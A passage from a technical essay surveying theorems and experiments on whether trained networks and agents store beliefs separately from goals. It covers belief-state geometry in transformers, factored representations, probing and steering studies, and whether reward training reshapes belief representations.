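Suppose there are ten lotteries, with λ equal to 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. After one growl from the left, the agent should prefer a bet on another growl from the left to the seven lotteries up to 0.65, which gives an estimate of 0.7 for the true 0.745. After three growls it should prefer the bet to eight of them, which gives 0.8 for the true 0.846. With K lotteries, the average squared error is at most

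2 × average regret + 1/(4K²)

For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises this bound to 0.15, so the method needs very competent agents.

An outsider can sometimes recover the update rule as well. Nayebi assumes that a finite set of predictions contains everything relevant and that each new action and observation changes the unscaled predictions linearly. The outsider must also be able to question the agent after enough different histories, and Nayebi suggests that this suits restricted settings where the agent can be reset. The recovered rule describes how predictions should change in that world. The agent's answers are consistent with the rule, but the agent may not have used it to produce them.

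### What has to be in the network

Three conclusions are easy to confuse here. The first is that an outsider can recover a model of the dynamics from the agent's behaviour. The second is that the agent's current memory must distinguish certain histories. The third is that the network stores a belief in a separate part, which is closest to what people usually mean by separating beliefs from goals.

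| Theorem | Dynamics recoverable from behaviour | Memory must keep histories apart | Belief stored in a separate part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wentworth | not shown | yes, if their beliefs differ | not shown |
| Richens and colleagues | yes, if the agent sees the state | not shown | not shown |
| Cifuentes | yes, if goals refer to true states | not shown | not shown |
| Nayebi, simple bets | not shown when the state is hidden | yes, if a confident bet reverses | not shown |
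| Nayebi, bets against lotteries | predictions, and their update rule if it is linear | yes, if predictions differ by enough | not shown |

Nayebi does derive a result that he calls informational modularity, but it doesn't require an agent to reserve separate parts of its memory for different facts. Suppose some tests are about the tiger's growls and others are about an audible lamp. An agent with low regret overall must distinguish the histories that matter for each group of tests, though the bound is looser for groups that seldom come up. It could do this with a single number that encodes both facts, such as the net count of growls plus a half if the lamp is probably on.

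He also shows that if two agents' regret on the same tests approaches zero, and neither makes distinctions that the confident bets don't require, their memories must match up to a relabelling. Any reversible relabelling is allowed, so a probe trained on one network could still fail on the other. Such memories can also be coarser than the belief, since histories with different beliefs may require the same confident bets.

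Theorems about choices alone could not show that a network stores its beliefs separately from its goals. A network with the penalty-dependent counter makes the same choices as one that stores the plain net count, so the two have the same regret on every goal.

Wentworth and Nayebi assume that the memory depends only on the history and that the agent receives its goal when it has to choose, which rules out the penalty-dependent counter. Under that assumption, competence at many goals determines how much the memory has to contain. Their theorems don't establish whether the goal will change how a network stores what it sees if the network knows the goal while it is still observing.

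## From 2024: networks trained to predict, and agents built on them

Under Nayebi's theorem, an agent can merge two histories if the same yes-or-no report is best after both. A network trained to predict the next item in a sequence has less freedom to merge histories. Its training loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the item that came next, and even a small error in its probabilities raises this loss on average.

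Suppose a network trained to predict growls in the tiger problem makes the same prediction after one growl from the left as after three. The probability that the next growl also comes from the left is 0.745 after one and 0.846 after three. If the two histories are equally common, the network's best single prediction is 0.796, and its loss is about 0.011 bits per prediction higher than that of a network that distinguishes them. This gap is small compared with the best possible loss of 0.72 bits, but training can still reduce it. The loss doesn't depend on doors or penalties, so task reward doesn't determine which histories the network is trained to distinguish.

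An observation may not help to predict the next one but still help to predict a later one. Suppose a source produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. The first bit doesn't help to predict the second, but a network that forgets it can't predict the third. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues argued from cases like this that optimal next-token prediction requires keeping all the information from the past that helps to predict any future observation. For recurrent networks, this follows from an existing theorem. A transformer can look back at its earlier inputs, so for transformers it was a hypothesis to test.

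Prediction still gives a network no reason to track a hidden difference that observations never reveal, such as the setting of the silent lamp.

### A belief drawn as a triangle

Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which have hidden states and observations but no actions or rewards. Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. In the version that *Beliefs in feedback* sets out, the state moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays the same. It then produces its own letter with probability a, or else one of the other two letters at random. With x = 0.05 and a = 0.85, the filter gives these beliefs:

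| Tokens seen | State A | State B | State C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

The order of the tokens matters here, unlike the order of the growls, because the state can change and recent tokens are better evidence.

Three probabilities that add up to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token's update squeezes the triangle into a smaller one nearer that token's corner. Applying the three updates in every possible sequence produces copies within copies, so the set of all beliefs forms a fractal.

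The researchers fitted a linear map from the transformer's residual stream, a vector of 64 numbers, to the exact beliefs. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted on 20% of the data also reproduced it on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the regression would not produce the fractal from just any high-dimensional data.

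These controls can't distinguish beliefs from next-token probabilities, because each is a linear function of the other here. With the numbers above, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × the belief in state A.

The process with two random bits is a better test, because many of its 36 possible beliefs give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between the network's representations of these beliefs agreed well with the distances between the exact beliefs (R² of 0.95) and poorly with those between the next-token probabilities (0.31). However, they found this geometry only when they combined the activations from all layers. No single layer, including the last, represented it well, so a policy attached to the last layer would receive less than the full belief.

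Shai and colleagues found by experiment that their networks represent beliefs linearly. Accurate prediction does not require this, since they cite a hand-built transformer that predicts this process perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly. They did not test whether their networks carry out the filter's update, and their processes had only three to five hidden states. For natural language, they expect the full belief to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could hold it only in compressed form.

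### Keeping unrelated facts apart

One way to compress a belief is to split it into separate beliefs about each part of the world. If the world has five unrelated parts with three states each, it has 243 combined states, and a belief over them takes 242 numbers. Five separate beliefs take only 10. If the parts are independent given the observations, the split loses no information, because the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities.

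Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns one combined belief about several processes or a separate belief about each. They ran five processes side by side, three of them versions of Mess3, and combined the five outputs at each step into one of 432 token labels. Nothing in the labels showed that there were five processes. After training, 11 dimensions of the residual stream accounted for 95% of the variation in activations, compared with about 100 before training. The combined belief would have needed 135 dimensions. The five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A larger network, with ample room for the combined belief, also learned separate beliefs.

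The researchers then sometimes replaced the token with a random one, which made predictions from separate beliefs less accurate. A genuine token is evidence about all five processes and a random one is evidence about none, but an observer can't tell which it has seen. This uncertainty correlates the five beliefs, and separate beliefs can't represent the correlation. The networks still came to use about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When 20% of tokens were random, they stayed close to that number. With more noise, they later expanded into extra dimensions and improved their predictions. Recurrent networks showed the same tendency, though less clearly as they grew larger.

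This is good evidence that small networks tend to store unrelated facts separately, even when this makes them somewhat less accurate. A goal supplied as an input might be stored separately for the same reason. But the experiments involved no goals and no choice of actions, and a network that acts has to combine its goal with its belief at some point.

### Beliefs about another agent's goal

*Beliefs in feedback* applies the same idea to two automata, where each one's output selects the rule the other follows next. After a four-layer transformer learned to predict their outputs, linear probes recovered the beliefs about both automata with an R² of at least 0.992. This is less impressive given that the probes already reached at least 0.83 before the transformer was trained, in a version with the automata's roles swapped.

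The intervention is stronger evidence. The researchers estimated how the residual stream varies with the belief about each automaton. They then edited the activations to insert a different belief about one automaton while leaving the other alone. The target was the prediction that Bayes' rule gives for the new pair of beliefs. They scored each edit by the share of the gap it closed:

share closed = 1 − D(edited, target) / D(unedited, target)

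Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the main experiment, the edits closed about 98% of the gap. Inserting a belief partway between the old and new ones also moved the prediction partway.

The method worked less well when one of the automata was the simple nonunifilar source. In one arrangement, the edits closed 90% of the gap between prediction and target for this process and 74% for its partner. With the roles swapped, they closed 69% of the gap for the process but widened the gap for its partner by 41%, and the researchers don't know why.

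Even the successful edits show only that the network's output depends on the stored belief. Because the researchers made them after the last layer and at the last position in the sequence, the edits can't show whether the network would carry an altered belief forward into later predictions.

*Beliefs in feedback* also proves that the two beliefs stay independent if they start independent and the observer sees everything that passes between the automata. This result resembles the argument that a policy cancels out of its own agent's belief, and both require a complete record for the same reason.

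Suppose an observer is predicting an agent in the tiger problem and doesn't know whether the agent's penalty is 20 or 100. If the agent can listen as long as it likes, it should open a door at a lead of two growls if the penalty is 20 and three if it is 100. An observer who hears the growls can keep separate beliefs about the tiger and the penalty. If the lead reaches two and the agent listens again, the observer learns that the penalty is 100, but its belief about the tiger stays at 0.970 until the next growl.

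An observer who can't hear the growls and learns only that the agent opened the right door needs a joint belief about the tiger's location and the penalty. Given that choice, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.970 if the penalty is 20 and 0.995 if it is 100.

The researchers measured this effect in another pair of automata. When they hid either automaton's output, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the exact beliefs rose from 8 to about 22. In the trained transformers, the number rose in all ten comparisons, from an average of 16 to about 27.

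The penalty in the tiger example belongs to the agent being watched, so to the observer it is a fact about the world, like the tiger's position. A language model might similarly hold one belief about a writer's circumstances and another about what the writer wants. Finding them in separate subspaces would not show whether the model's beliefs would change if its own reward did. The theorems in *Beliefs in feedback* also apply very widely, because any pair of interacting sequences can be described as the behaviour of two agents. Two separable beliefs are therefore not evidence that the data came from two agents.

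### Poker hands and ordinary text

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic setting in *Emergent World Beliefs*. They generated more than two million hands of six-player Texas Hold'em with simulated players and trained a GPT-2-style transformer to fill in missing parts of the written records. They then probed the network for two quantities.

The first was the rank of a hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe identified it about 80% of the time and a small nonlinear probe about 98%. But the player's cards and those on the table determine the rank, so this result doesn't show that the network represents uncertainty. The second was equity, the chance that a hand will win, which depends on opponents' cards that the player can't see. The nonlinear probe's estimates correlated with simulated equity at 0.59, so they accounted for about a third of its variation.

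Equity is an imperfect test of whether a network's beliefs are independent of a goal. It is a single number defined in terms of winning, and many different beliefs about the opponents' cards give the same equity. The simulated players also used equity to decide how to bet, so tracking it would have helped a network trained to reconstruct their games, even if the network tracked little else about the hidden cards.

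Equity was easiest to read in the early layers and faded in later ones. Kamel and colleagues attribute this to later layers keeping only what the prediction requires. They caution that their simulated games may be too simple, that they had no second dataset to check the findings against, and that the results may not extend to other domains.

Beliefs are harder to find in networks trained on ordinary text, because researchers have no exact beliefs to compare with the activations. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched instead for the shapes that beliefs would form. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Levinson took the 16,384 features that one such autoencoder found in layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B and grouped those that pointed in related directions. In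 13 groups, the activity appeared to fill a triangle, the shape for three hidden states, or a tetrahedron, the shape for four. On a toy transformer with known beliefs, the method had recovered all five hidden processes, with an average R² of 0.61.

Separate features could also produce a triangle if each covered a different region of it. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed near the corners or in the interior, and two of those passed in both. Levinson also assembled groups of random features. Three of these groups passed the initial screening for shape. None of the three passed the prediction test according to the reported figures, but one did according to one caption.

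Levinson then pushed the activations towards particular corners and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched. The best group, which seems to track whether a passage is in the first, second or third person, scored 0.419. Random groups scored up to 0.358, so steering did little to distinguish the real candidates from them. The group with the most consistent predictive advantage had no clear meaning, and Levinson suggests that it may combine several overlapping distinctions. The method is a promising way to find candidates, but the results are weak evidence for beliefs, because Levinson tested only one layer of one model and did not prove that the model tracks a hidden state.

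### Whether reward reaches the belief

An agent can use a predictive network as its memory and a policy to turn that memory into actions. The training determines whether this design keeps the textbook division between filter and policy. A network learns by following a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the loss. If the gradient from the reward passes through the policy into the part that computes the belief, the goal can change the filter. An engineer can prevent this by blocking the gradient between the policy and the belief part, or by freezing the belief part before training the policy.

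In *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (2019), Gregor, Rezende and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an early agent of this kind. A recurrent network turned first-person views and past actions into a memory, which they called a belief state. The policy took this memory as input, as did a second network that predicted what the agent would later see if it performed given actions.

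They found that training a network to predict only the next view was not enough in practice to make it remember the layout. The last few frames almost determine the next one, so a network that forgets a building behind the agent predicts almost as well until the agent turns round. Training the network to predict views many steps ahead made remembering the layout more useful.

They tested this in a simulated city where a scripted policy moved the agent between random locations. There was no reward, so any map in the memory came from prediction. A separately trained decoder could draw the city from above, including buildings that were no longer in view. Training the network to tell the true future from other possibilities gave the most accurate estimates of the agent's position but poor maps, while training it to generate the future view gave the best maps. The choice of prediction task therefore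 affected what the network kept, even though prediction should in theory preserve everything relevant to future observations.

In their experiments with reward, Gregor and colleagues trained the prediction and the policy together on a shared belief network, so reward gradients reached the belief. Adding prediction helped the agents learn their tasks from less experience, but joint training made the map harder to form or decode. The researchers offered three possible reasons: the reward gradient may have altered the belief, the changing policy may have altered the agent's experiences, or the network may have kept the map but stored it differently. Only the first would mean that reward acted directly on the belief, and the experiments didn't separate the three.

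Xiao (2026), in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, makes the belief more explicit. RWKV is a recurrent architecture whose memory stays the same size however long the input is. In Xiao's design, the policy receives two quantities computed from this memory, an estimate of the hidden state and a measure of uncertainty. Training uses an ordinary reinforcement learning loss, and Xiao describes nothing that would block its gradient, so in the full design reward can change how the network computes both quantities. The design therefore doesn't enforce a separation between beliefs and goals, though training might produce one.

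Xiao's pilot experiment resembles a tiger problem in which the reliability of the growls is unknown. A hidden label is +1 or −1, and each reading equals the label plus noise whose standard deviation, σ, varies between episodes. The agent can wait, losing 0.05, or guess, gaining 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. If the two labels are equally likely at the start and σ is known, the log odds of +1 are 2/σ² times the sum of the readings. When the readings add up to 1, the probability of +1 is over 99.9% if σ is 0.5 but only 80% if σ is 1.2. The agent therefore has to judge how noisy the readings are as well as add them up.

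| Memory in the pilot | Average return | Return with noisier readings than in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.909 | 0.630 |
| plain recurrent summary | 0.924 | 0.643 |
| estimate and uncertainty | 0.919 | 0.650 |

The differences between the two recurrent agents are smaller than the variation Xiao reports across three training runs. The agent with no memory also did almost as well as the others, presumably because it could wait for one extreme reading, so the task hardly tests belief tracking. With noisier readings, adding a training target that pulled the agent's estimates towards the correct probabilities reduced its return from 0.650 to 0.634. Xiao doesn't specify whether training adjusted the running statistics behind the estimate and the uncertainty, so it is unclear whether reward shaped the pilot's belief.

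| Agent | What trains the belief part | Can reward change it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chattopadhayay and Halder's external filter | nothing, because the filter is fixed | no |
| Gregor and colleagues, simulated city | prediction | no, because there is no reward |
| Gregor and colleagues, agents trained on tasks | prediction and reward | yes |
| *Agent-BRACE* | training that includes task success | yes |
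| Xiao, full design | reward | yes |
| Xiao, pilot | not specified | unclear |

Blocking the gradient protects the belief part only from direct changes. If the belief part keeps learning from the agent's own experience, the goal still affects which situations it learns about. A policy that also receives the raw observations can bypass the belief. Freezing the belief part removes the first problem, but the agent can't learn to track anything its predictive training left out, such as the silent lamp.

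None of these studies probes the same belief in one network before and after training on reward. Researchers could train a network to predict, record its activations on a fixed set of histories, train it further on reward, and then run it on the same histories. Reusing the histories would rule out the changed experiences that complicate Gregor and colleagues' result. If the original probe failed after reward training but a newly fitted one worked, the information would still be there in a different form. If both failed, reward training would probably have removed the information or made it much harder to read. Repeating the experiment from the same starting network with a different reward would help show whether the change depended on the goal or would follow any further training.
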